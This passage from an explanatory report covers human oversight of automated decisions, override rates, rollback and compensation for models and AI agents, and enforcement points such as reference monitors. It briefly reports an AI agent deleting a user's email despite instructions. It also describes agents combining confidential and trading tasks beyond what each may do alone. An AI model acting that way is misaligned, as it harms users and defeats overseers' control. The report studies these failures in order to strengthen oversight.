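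Article 14 also requires providers to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it will achieve much, because the duty falls on the provider, while many causes of the bias, such as workload and motivation, lie with the deployer. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that bias affected a decision requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

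California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, aims to stop employers from leaving decisions about discipline and dismissal to software alone. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject, SB 7, in October 2025.

### Whether reviewers correct the right cases

Prison staff in Catalonia use the RisCanvi system to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. These figures suggest automation bias but don't prove it, because the agreement rate also includes all the inmates the system rated low-risk, probably often correctly.

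The study's own experiments are better evidence. Participants judged defendants in invented criminal cases with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming a view. The city could therefore have caseworkers read the claim and record a provisional decision before they see the score. But caseworkers who receive only flagged claims would still know that the screen had flagged each one. Mixing in some unflagged claims would solve this.

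People may also correct the wrong cases. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people made predictions with advice from an algorithm or another person. Some could adjust the advice and others had to accept it. Participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate, so being able to adjust the advice made decisions worse on average. It also made people seven percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm. An organisation that adds a reviewer could therefore gain public acceptance for a system while making it less accurate. However, the participants were not professionals and had no special knowledge of the cases.

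*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 people who worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose whom to hire or lend to in 12 pairs of real applicants, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. A third of the participants had no AI support, a third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

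The professionals followed neither model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by just following the model. Yet the generic model still changed the result. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. They no longer did so with the fair model, and they discriminated against women with the generic one.

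The researchers had told the third group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed that model as readily as others followed the fair model. That is a problem for a law that relies on awareness, although the warning concerned discrimination, not automation bias. The experiment also shows that frequent disagreement with a system does not protect against its bias. A small influence in the same direction on every case can bias decisions, even if reviewers depart from the advice nearly half the time.

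#### Better results in the field

The strongest evidence for human review comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could consult an algorithm for some families but not for others. The algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years, and the teams were free to ignore it. The researchers followed the 4,681 children in the trial through hospital records.

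Children in the group with the algorithm had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but the effect on an index of six kinds of harm is significant. The teams seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to suffer less harm than equivalent children in the control group, and investigators found more injuries among the children they visited.

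The trial also found signs that the algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores. With it, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. Only 170 of the children in the trial were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Reductions in health disparities between groups were not statistically significant.

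People using the algorithm also appeared to make more equitable decisions than the algorithm would have made alone, since it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children. But no county let the algorithm decide alone, because state law requires investigations in some cases whatever the score. The comparison therefore relied on a simulation, which assumed that the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. On children's health, the results for people using the algorithm were not statistically distinguishable from those of a simulation that made favourable assumptions about the algorithm.

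Unlike many reviewers, these social workers had important information beyond the family history that the algorithm used, because they also heard the new allegation. They discussed each case, had final authority and received a score rather than an instruction. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes expressed uncertainty. A caseworker who can call the claimant's employer is in a similar position, while one who sees only the data the system has already used is closer to Sele and Chugunova's participants.

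Algorithmic scores can also have little effect on experienced professionals' decisions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models of similar accuracy, which placed 73% of applicants in different tenths of the score range, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Applicants whose higher score was shown were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

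This is only partly reassuring, because the margin of error allows an effect of about one percentage point. The university admitted only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so a lucky score could have raised their chance of admission by a quarter without the study detecting it. The officers may also have ignored the scores altogether rather than corrected the model's errors. Lee and colleagues warn against reading the result as a general endorsement of human review.

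### What an override rate hides

The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change, doesn't show whether they change the right ones, though organisations often cite it as evidence that review is real. Suppose a skilled caseworker reviews all 3,360 flags and overturns 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. A second caseworker who overturned the same number of flags at random would have the same override rate.

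| | Skilled reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags overturned, of 1,960 | 1,176 | 727 |
| Rightful flags overturned, of 1,400 | 70 | 519 |
| All flags overturned, of 3,360 | 1,246 | 1,246 |
| Override rate | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Honest claimants whose payments still stop | 784 | 1,233 |
| Fraudulent claims that the city still stops | 1,330 | 881 |

The two would look identical on a dashboard, but with the random reviewer, 449 more honest claimants lose their payments each year and the city pays 449 more fraudulent claims.

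The override rate can't distinguish them because it combines two unknowns. If w is the share of flags that are wrong, c the share of wrongful flags that the reviewer overturns, and f the share of rightful flags that the reviewer overturns, then

override rate = w × c + (1 − w) × f

For the skilled reviewer, this is 0.583 × 0.60 + 0.417 × 0.05 = 0.371. Many other values of c and f give the same result. A reviewer who cleared no honest claimants could also reach 37.1% by overturning 89% of the rightful flags.

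The rate also depends on how accurate the software is. If the supplier improved the screen until only 5% of its flags were wrong, the same skilled reviewer would overturn just 7.8% of them, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become careless. Similarly, Catalonia's 96.8% agreement rate would be excellent if the system were right 97% of the time and the overrides fell on its mistakes.

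An override rate near zero is still worth investigating when the city knows that more than half its flags are wrong. But a target for overrides would be a mistake, because caseworkers could meet it by overturning flags at random. A lender that overturned enough scores at random could even argue in court that it did not draw strongly on them, though no applicant would be better off on average.

### Planted cases and outcome checks

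The city can measure c and f separately by adding test cases to the caseworkers' queue. These would be claims that investigators have already settled, with the names changed, so no real payment would depend on the result. Given 20 honest and 20 fraudulent claims, the skilled reviewer would overturn, on average, 12 honest claims and one fraudulent claim, while the random reviewer would overturn about seven of each. Chance could hide a difference between two good caseworkers, but someone who was guessing would rarely score like the skilled reviewer.

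Airports test security screeners this way, using software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screeners notice them. Anthropic tested in the same way whether people would reject planted dangerous commands, and the result was far more worrying than anything the ordinary approval rate could have shown by itself.

Planted cases reveal only the mistakes their designers thought to include. Caseworkers who are good at recognising double pay may still miss a renumbered building. They may also work more carefully if they can tell which claims are tests. The city should therefore check outcomes too, by fully investigating random samples of both upheld and overturned flags. About 47 out of 50 flags overturned by the skilled reviewer would turn out to involve honest claimants, compared with about 29 out of 50 for the random reviewer. The sample of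 upheld flags matters just as much, because the remaining wrongful stops are among those flags.

Caseworkers should see the results. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the system's, had been right. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A caseworker who learns that most of the missed cases involved irregular pay can ask for payslips in similar cases.

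### Green's case against oversight rules

Rules that merely require a human reviewer may do more harm than having no rule, the policy scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that most expect people to do things the evidence shows they can't do reliably, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and correcting its errors. The rules then make flawed systems look acceptable. A government can answer objections to a benefits-screening algorithm by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision. When the algorithm causes harm, the government can blame the caseworker, and the people who bought the algorithm and set its threshold escape scrutiny.

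Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public, or a body that answers to it, would then examine and approve the case. If the evidence was poor, the agency could not use the system. The Joint Committee on Human Rights shares part of this concern. It found that technology developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify and prevent harm.

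British financial regulators raised similar doubts about relying on human review in a 2022 discussion paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning, noting that reviewers may defer to a model or lack the understanding to challenge it. This matters for banks, which have long given staff the final say over models that most of them did not build.

There is evidence that individual reviewers catch errors. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child-welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow a risk score when the software displayed an incorrect one, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also cite research from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff narrowed the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. But they also cite a study of bail in Kentucky,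 where judges departed from the recommended default in ways that treated Black defendants more harshly. Discretion can correct a system or make it worse, which supports Green's demand for evidence about the particular arrangement.

Human review can also serve purposes that evidence about accuracy doesn't measure. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof et al., 2023) distinguishes several roles for people in automated systems, including correcting decisions, justifying them and taking responsibility for them. A claimant may want someone to listen, and may have circumstances that no test case anticipated. These are good reasons for a right to reach a person, but weaker reasons to let an agency count that person as a safeguard against errors, since a sympathetic caseworker may still uphold most of the wrongful stops.

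Critics could also object that Green's proposal requires proof that isn't available in some fields. The city can eventually find out whether a claim was fraudulent, but no later event shows whether a university should have admitted a particular applicant. The university could still test part of its process, as Lee and colleagues did when they checked whether arbitrary differences in scores changed decisions. If an agency can't do even a partial test, it has little basis for telling the public that review makes the system safe.

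Requiring proof would also delay systems that might help people, and the Colorado algorithm seems to have helped. But the county introduced that algorithm through a trial, so it could show afterwards that children had benefited. Green's proposal would allow careful trials of this kind, provided that someone examines the results before the agency relies on the algorithm.

The city could adopt both positions by guaranteeing every claimant a person who can restore a payment, and separately requiring evidence before it relies on caseworkers to make the screen acceptable. Before launch, caseworkers would review settled claims under their actual workload. If they overturned less than half of the wrongful flags, a flag could not stop a payment until an investigator had established fraud. The skilled reviewer, who overturns 60%, would pass, but 784 honest claimants a year would still lose their payments.

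## Rollback and repair: undoing a model, an action or a harm

Even careful human review misses some mistakes, and someone has to correct them. Rollback means returning something to an earlier state, but people use the word for four different kinds of repair.

| What goes back | In the city | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| The model version | The supplier reinstalls last year's model | Every payment the newer model stopped |
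| A running task | Software halts a half-finished fraud investigation and reverses its steps | Anything already sent out, such as a letter to a landlord |
| A decision | An official cancels the stop | Late fees and debts from the missed payment |
| The affected person's position | The city pays the arrears, the late fees and the interest on a loan | Losses that money can't make good, such as an eviction |

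A supplier that offers "full rollback" probably means restoring an earlier version of the model, while a claimant wants the lost money back and the consequences of losing it put right. When nobody can erase an effect, a second action, such as a refund, can sometimes offset it. Engineers and lawyers both call this compensation.

### Releasing and reversing a model version

A staged release limits the number of people a faulty version can harm. The city would send a small share of claims through the new model, compare its flags with the old model's, and increase the share if it found nothing wrong. But a stage small enough to be safe may be too small to reveal a fault. If a new version flagged 3% of honest claims instead of 2%, and handled 5% of claims for four weeks, it would flag about 17 out of 385. The old version would have flagged about 13, and chance often produces differences of that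 size.

A shadow run avoids this problem. Both versions score every claim, but only the old version's flags stop payments. Over four weeks, the new version would produce about 334 flags and the old one about 258. Before the new version cost anyone money, investigators could look into the claims on which the two disagreed.

If a fault appears later, the supplier can reinstall the previous version. This requires the old model, its threshold and rules, and the software that turned records into features. A threshold of 0.80 chosen for one model may flag far more claims with another. The incoming data must also still have the meaning that the old version was built for.

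### Knight Capital's failed reversal

The trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software cost it more than $460 million in 2012, made the problem worse by removing its new code. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. It describes the following sequence:

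1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once it had filled an order, and did not retest the function.
2. From 27 July 2012 Knight installed new code on a few servers at a time. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg.
3. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
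4. On 1 August seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.
5. While the system was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so incoming orders began to activate it there as well.

The staff had brought back the old code, but the orders still carried a flag that now meant something else. Disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to do so. Before the market opened, Knight's software had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them, and Knight missed a chance to prevent the losses.

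Changing the code could not have removed the positions Knight had already acquired, including about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. The trades had also moved prices for other investors.

The city's plan for drift alarms is its equivalent of disconnecting. After an alarm, a flag couldn't stop a payment until a caseworker had checked the claim, which would give staff time to look for the fault.

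### Compensating transactions

Database engineers worked out how to undo a series of actions long before AI agents existed. A transaction is a group of changes that a database either makes completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the software usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, which is impractical for a task that lasts hours or days. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a task into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and giving each one a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on, that offsets it. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either the whole series T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ runs, or the task fails after some step j and the system runs

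T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The city could treat a payment stop in this way.

| Step | Action | Prepared offsetting step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark the claim as suspect | Remove the mark |
| 2 | Withhold €500 | Pay €500 |
| 3 | Tell the housing office that the benefit has stopped | Send a correction |
| 4 | Demand repayment of last month's benefit | Cancel the demand |

If, just before step 4, a caseworker found the payslip that explained everything, the software would correct the message to the housing office, pay the €500 and remove the mark, in that order. Working backwards corrects later steps before the earlier ones they relied on.

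Compensation corrects the current value rather than restoring an old one. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, when a customer cancels an airline seat, the software must subtract one from the current number of reservations, because restoring the number from before the booking would erase any bookings and cancellations made since. If the claimant received a €40 heating allowance after the stop, paying €500 would leave the €40 in place, whereas resetting the account to its March balance would delete it. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* points out that the result may still differ from what would have happened without the mistake, as it does for a claimant who gets the €500 after a month of worry.

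Compensating steps can fail too, for instance because of a bug or a missing file. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested preparing an alternative version of the step or having a programmer repair it by hand. They also wanted the system to store the code for each compensating step before the original step took effect. Similarly, an office that sends automated letters in bulk should write its correction letter before sending them.

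### Undoing what an agent did

AI agents' actions are harder to reverse because agents choose their steps as they go, so nobody can list them in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), describes software that logs every tool an agent uses. When a step fails, the software tries it again and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and uses a matching tool to offset each completed step. For example, if an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car, the software cancels both bookings.

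If the software finds no tool for cancelling a step, it assumes that the step had no side effects. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification. It is dangerous because a missing tool can also mean that the step cannot be undone, as with sending a letter. It is safer to assume that a step with no known remedy is irreversible.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, note that software can always restore an agent's working context to an earlier point, but only some of the agent's effects on the outside world are reversible. They tested a method for users who change their instructions partway through a task. It finds the earliest action that has lasting effects and conflicts with the new instructions, then goes back to just before that action. In simulated tasks, the method gave results about as good as starting again and wasted about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

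Restoring only an agent's memory can cause new harm. An agent returned to the moment before it paid someone's arrears may pay them again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) warns about such duplicates. An organisation can prevent them by keeping a record of the agent's outside effects that survives the rollback.

Most research on persistent agents does not deal with recovery. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. These mechanisms variously correct an agent's stored facts, compensate for a half-finished task or undo an outside effect such as a payment, and the last kind was the rarest. The share of works with any such mechanism rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026, but they found none that reported how often recovery succeeded after a fault or what resources it took. The collection is not exhaustive, but the gap is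 too large to be explained by selection alone.

### Five classes of reversibility

An organisation can better decide what an agent may do if it knows beforehand which actions it could undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, shown here with examples from a benefit office.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | Reading a payroll record |
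| R1 | Exactly restorable | Editing a private draft after saving a copy |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Booking an interpreter with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3 | Hard to recover without a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a caseworker's access to the system |
| R4 | Irreversible | Sending a claimant's file to the wrong employer |

Exact restoration requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the person or agent responsible can write it back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A log of the old values meets only the first requirement. If a city stops a payment and the claimant's bank charges for an overdraft as a result, the third requirement is not met, even if the city has perfect records and full authority to pay.

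Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to classify 536 tools that agents can use. They put 333 in R0 (no outside effect) and 115 in R4 (irreversible), so by these draft labels more than half of the tools with any outside effect were irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 (50.7%) matched the draft and 67 were more severe. An AI system had proposed most of the review ratings and Sufi had approved them in batches, so the match rate measures neither accuracy nor agreement between independent people. But it suggests that a tool's description often leaves its class unclear. Some of the differences depended on whether an outsider might notice a change and who could reverse it, which vary from one organisation to another.

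Their experiments on files test whether restoring an earlier state is the right aim. An agent edited a file, someone else sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways. The results were the same for all four versions of the file they used.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Merge the versions |
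|---|---|---|---|
| No further edits | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept |

Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original file, so a simple test would have counted every restore as a success. If the city restored claimants' records from a copy made in March, it could likewise delete the record of a baby born in May. Merging is safer, but a person still has to settle direct conflicts.

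The same action can also belong to different classes in different settings. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box and then reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

Waghmare and Sufi caution that their results don't show how often recovery works in general, because they chose the scenarios to probe particular claims. No two people edited a file at the same moment, and no organisation used the system in its daily work. The study does not establish that the labels are right across all 536 tools or that using them reduces harm.

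### A bad quarter in the city

Suppose the supplier's newest model relies heavily on the payroll record. Soon after its release, employers start to include travel expenses in the pay they report, which makes many honest people appear to earn more than they declared. The screen now flags 3% of honest claims instead of 2%, and the city's monitoring misses the change for a quarter. In that time the city receives 25,000 claims and the screen flags 1,085 of them, 350 fraudulent and 735 honest.

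The supplier reinstalls the previous model, which relied less on payroll data. The error rate for new claims falls back to 2%, but none of the 735 honest claimants gets a payment back.

The city has to find them before it can help them. If it kept decision traces, it can list the 1,085 flagged claims in minutes. Otherwise it may have only a payment ledger, in which a claim stopped by the screen looks the same as one that ended because the claimant found a job. The city might then have to go through all 25,000 claims, although other records would probably narrow the search. The table uses the earlier figures of 20 minutes and €15 per review.

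| | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to re-examine | 1,085 | Up to 25,000 |
| Working time | 362 hours | Up to 8,333 hours |
| Cost | €16,275 | Up to €375,000 |

The old model also flags 2% of honest claims. If the city ran it on the flagged claims to decide more quickly which payments to restore, it would probably flag some 490 of the 735 again, and only about 245 people would get their money. The city would have wronged the other 490 even without the new model, and it has no good reason to leave them out.

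Human review would work better. The skilled caseworker, who overturns 60% of wrongful flags, would restore 441 of the payments and miss 294. The city now knows the cause, so it could improve on that result by telling caseworkers to look for travel expenses in the payroll record.

The review would take one caseworker about ten weeks, or five caseworkers two weeks. The city could restore all 1,085 payments immediately and check them afterwards. It would lose €200 a week that it can't recover on each fraudulent claim, which would cost up to €70,000 for each week of the review. That is about €95 for every honest claimant who gets paid a week sooner, which seems reasonable when the city caused the delay.

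Paying the missing benefits would not be enough to restore anyone's position, because the 735 wrongful stops also caused knock-on costs. At the earlier estimate of €600 each, these total about €441,000. The city could reimburse people based on receipts, which is accurate but slow, or pay everyone a flat sum, which is quick but gives too little to those who suffered most.

### Robodebt

Australia is still compensating people for an automated system that it switched off seven years ago. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the scheme known as Robodebt took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the fortnightly income they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year. If people could not explain the difference,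 the government issued them a debt and collected it from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

The Australian government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, as Justice Beach records in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. While the Robodebt scheme was running, a tribunal rejected income averaging as a basis for debts in numerous cases, but the government kept using it. A successful appeal could therefore cancel one person's debt without changing the method for everyone else.

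The government ended the scheme in 2019 and has since refunded debts or reduced them to zero. It distributed about A$112 million from a first settlement in 2022. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million as compensation for harm. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments based on an individual assessment will start in mid-2028, more than ten years after the government first pursued some of the recipients.

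The new settlement, which the government and the claimants' representatives negotiated and the court approved, also compensates only people who registered (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 did so, far fewer than the number the government had claimed owed debts. Administering the payments may cost up to another A$60 million. A registration rule prevents mistaken payments, but it also excludes people who have moved, missed the notice or grown tired of official letters. The city could pay its flat sum to everyone on its list of wrongful stops and require an application only from those who want more.

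Some of the harm cannot be repaired. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death. The judgment describes the suffering as something "for which no monetary compensation could ever be adequate".

### Correction, withdrawal and recall in the AI Act

Article 20 of the EU AI Act covers faulty systems but not the decisions they have already made. A provider with reason to consider that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies to systems that deployers already have, which must be returned, taken out of service or disabled. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If it learns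 that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

In the bad quarter, the city's supplier could comply with Article 20 by reinstalling the previous model and telling the city why. The article does not require anyone to find the 735 claimants, reopen their cases or pay their late fees. Those duties would have to come from national benefit law, the contract or other rules, such as Article 82 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to compensation for damage from unlawful data processing.

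The supplier might also argue that Article 20 did not apply. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a number, so it is unclear whether a rise in wrongful flags from 2% to 3% would make a system non-compliant. The city could settle this in its contract by naming an error rate above which the supplier must roll back the model, supply a list of affected claims within days and pay part of the cost of repair. The city has good reason to do this now, because the EU has postponed Article 20 to December 2027, and the article may not cover the city's existing screen until 2030.

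### Stale models, haste and permanent harm

Engineers often object that an old model may be worse than the faulty one. If the previous model had relied on payroll data just as heavily, reinstalling it would have achieved nothing. It may also be worse at detecting new kinds of fraud. Suppose it now caught 60% of fraudulent claims instead of 70%. The city would miss 200 more frauds a year and wrongly stop 980 fewer payments, and somebody would have to decide whether that was better. The city can make this choice on current evidence if it keeps the old model running in the background after replacing it. If neither model is good enough, the city should go back to having caseworkers check every flag.

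People may also take more risks if they believe they can undo the results. Yang, Pu and colleagues argue in *Task-State Governance* (2026) that an undo function invites over-reliance when users cannot tell what it will restore. Their software, TaskVM, labels an agent's actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible and shows users what a rollback would change before they start one. In automated tests, it restored the protected records in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents restored them in none of eight trials because neither had a restore command.

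They also asked 37 people to compare TaskVM with a chat interface, with both replaying the same work by an agent. Participants trusted TaskVM more and felt more in control of recovery, even though the outcomes were identical. Some of that trust may be deserved, since TaskVM discloses its limits. But a supplier could get a similar effect with an undo button that restores very little. Even TaskVM failed in two of its six trials, so the city should ask for measured recovery rates before it accepts reversibility as a reason to give a system more freedom.

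The objection that some harms are permanent is correct, and a person has to approve actions with such effects beforehand. Those actions are often hard to identify. Stopping a €500 payment for a week may be a nuisance for one household and lead to eviction for another, but the payment software records the same transaction in both cases. Waghmare and Sufi's system classifies an action by its most serious applicable effect. By that rule, the city should treat any stop that could leave rent unpaid as irreversible, even though most claimants would recover from it.

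### What to prepare before deployment

Most of these repairs depend on things that the city can't create once the damage has begun.

| Ready before launch | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The previous model with its threshold, rules and feature software | The supplier has nothing complete to reinstall |
| A manual procedure, and an official who may switch to it immediately | Payments keep stopping while staff look for the fault |
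| A tested offsetting step for each action | Staff improvise corrections, and some people get two payments or none |
| A way to list every claim that a given model version flagged | The city may have to search 25,000 claims |
| A fund, and a rule for paying people who have not applied | The people least able to complain get nothing |

Better monitoring would reduce the amount the city has to set aside in the fund, because the city would notice faults sooner. At the higher error rate, each week a fault goes undetected adds about 57 wrongful stops and €34,000 in costs beyond the arrears.

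A rehearsal would show whether the preparations work. The city could create 20 test claims, let a deliberately faulty model stop their payments, and have other staff update some of the records in the meantime. It would then roll back the model and repair the claims. The city would pass if all 20 payments resumed with arrears, none went out twice, and the later updates were still in the records. If it failed, the screen should not stop payments by itself.

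## Where governance functions should sit

Something has to enforce the rule that the screen may not stop payments by itself. The supplier could write the rule into the screen, or the city could program its payment software to ignore any stop that a caseworker has not signed. Either would work at first, but if the supplier later released a version of the screen without the rule, only the check in the payment software would still protect claimants.

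### Five places for a control

A control can sit inside the model, in the application around it, at an enforcement point that actions must pass before they take effect, in a service that several systems share, or in monitoring afterwards.

| Place | What it can prevent | What it can only detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Some bad proposals, by making them rarer | Its own uncertainty about a case | Without warning, on cases unlike those in its training |
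| Inside the application | Actions that the application's own code checks | Faults in its own code, once they appear in its log | An update changes the check along with the system |
| Enforcement point | Any action that breaks a rule written in advance | Harm from actions that the rules allow | An outage, a badly written rule, or an action that never reaches it |
| Shared control service | Harmful combinations of actions by several systems | Patterns across departments that no rule covers yet | One outage or bad rule affects every system |
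| Monitoring afterwards | Repetition, if someone responds | Everything about the action that has just happened | Late outcomes and unanswered alarms |

Controls inside the model include its training and the written instructions given to an AI agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that such instructions make violations less likely but cannot block them. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email had such an instruction. The model is still the best place for some repairs. If the supplier had retrained the screen so that one month of double pay no longer raised the score, the screen would not have flagged the March claim, and nobody would have needed to catch the mistake later.

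Checks in the application can use all the information the application has about a case. Kaptein and colleagues call the checks in an agent's own program self-regulation, because nobody can audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent. They conclude that such checks are not governance, which seems too strict. A supplier's check that blocks a wrongful stop passes the removal test, but the city can rely on it only as long as the supplier chooses to keep it.

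An enforcement point works regardless of what the model proposes, but it checks only actions, so it cannot catch omissions. In the English programme to prevent falls, nobody telephoned the people the model left off the list, so no check on outgoing calls could have found them.

A shared service can compare what several systems do. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank whose rules separate its advisers from its traders. An advisory agent reads confidential details of a pending deal, then gives a trading agent a task. Each agent acts within its own permissions, so only software that monitors both can block the exchange.

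*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), from the company SuperAgentX AI, recommends a shared service because organisations duplicate rules and enforce them inconsistently when every application has its own. If the city's fraud screen, housing software and debt-collection software each had its own copy of a rule about rent, someone would have to find and change all three whenever the law changed. The design can attach obligations to a permission, so that the service allows a stop only if the software also sends the claimant a letter.

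Monitoring comes too late for the case at hand, but it can reveal things the other controls can't. A checkpoint can't show that 58% of the screen's flags concern honest claims, which the city learns only by investigating the flagged claims.

### The reference monitor

James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices. The report set three requirements that security engineers still use to test enforcement points: every action must pass through the monitor, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough to verify.

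The city's monitor could be a small program, called the gate, between the screen and the payment software. Every action passes through it if the payment software accepts stops only from the gate. The city can test this by comparing the gate's log with the bank's list of payments that did not go out.

To protect the gate from alteration, the city would let the supplier's software send it requests but not edit its rules.

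The gate needs to be small because each yes-or-no fact it considers doubles the number of combinations to test. Suppose it considers four: whether a caseworker has signed, whether the payment covers rent, whether the day's limit on stops has run out, and whether the city has approved this version of the model. A tester could try all 2⁴ = 16 combinations in a morning. With 30 such facts there would be more than a billion, which is a good reason to keep complicated judgements about fraud out of the gate.

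Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a modern version for AI agents, which would handle a payment stop in this way:

1. The agent asks to stop a €500 payment on a particular claim.
2. The gate converts the request into a standard form, so that two differently worded requests for the same action get the same answer.
3. It compares the request with the current rules and facts, and then permits it, denies it or defers it to a person.
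4. If it permits the stop, it issues a signed permit that is valid only for that action.
5. The payment software carries out the stop only if it receives a valid permit.

If the gate breaks down, it issues no permits and no action goes ahead, which engineers call failing closed. In 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency shutdown, Fatmi's software denied or deferred the action every time. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. Fatmi works for the company that makes the software and ran the tests on a single workstation with simulated workloads.

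A reference monitor guarantees that the rules apply, but it can't ensure that they are good or verify that a signature reflects a real review.

### Checking before or after an action

Kaptein and colleagues regard the timing of the check as the most important design decision. Software can prevent a violation only if it evaluates the action beforehand. If it reads the logs afterwards, it can only record the violation and raise an alarm.

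They define a policy as a function that estimates the probability that a proposed action would break a rule:

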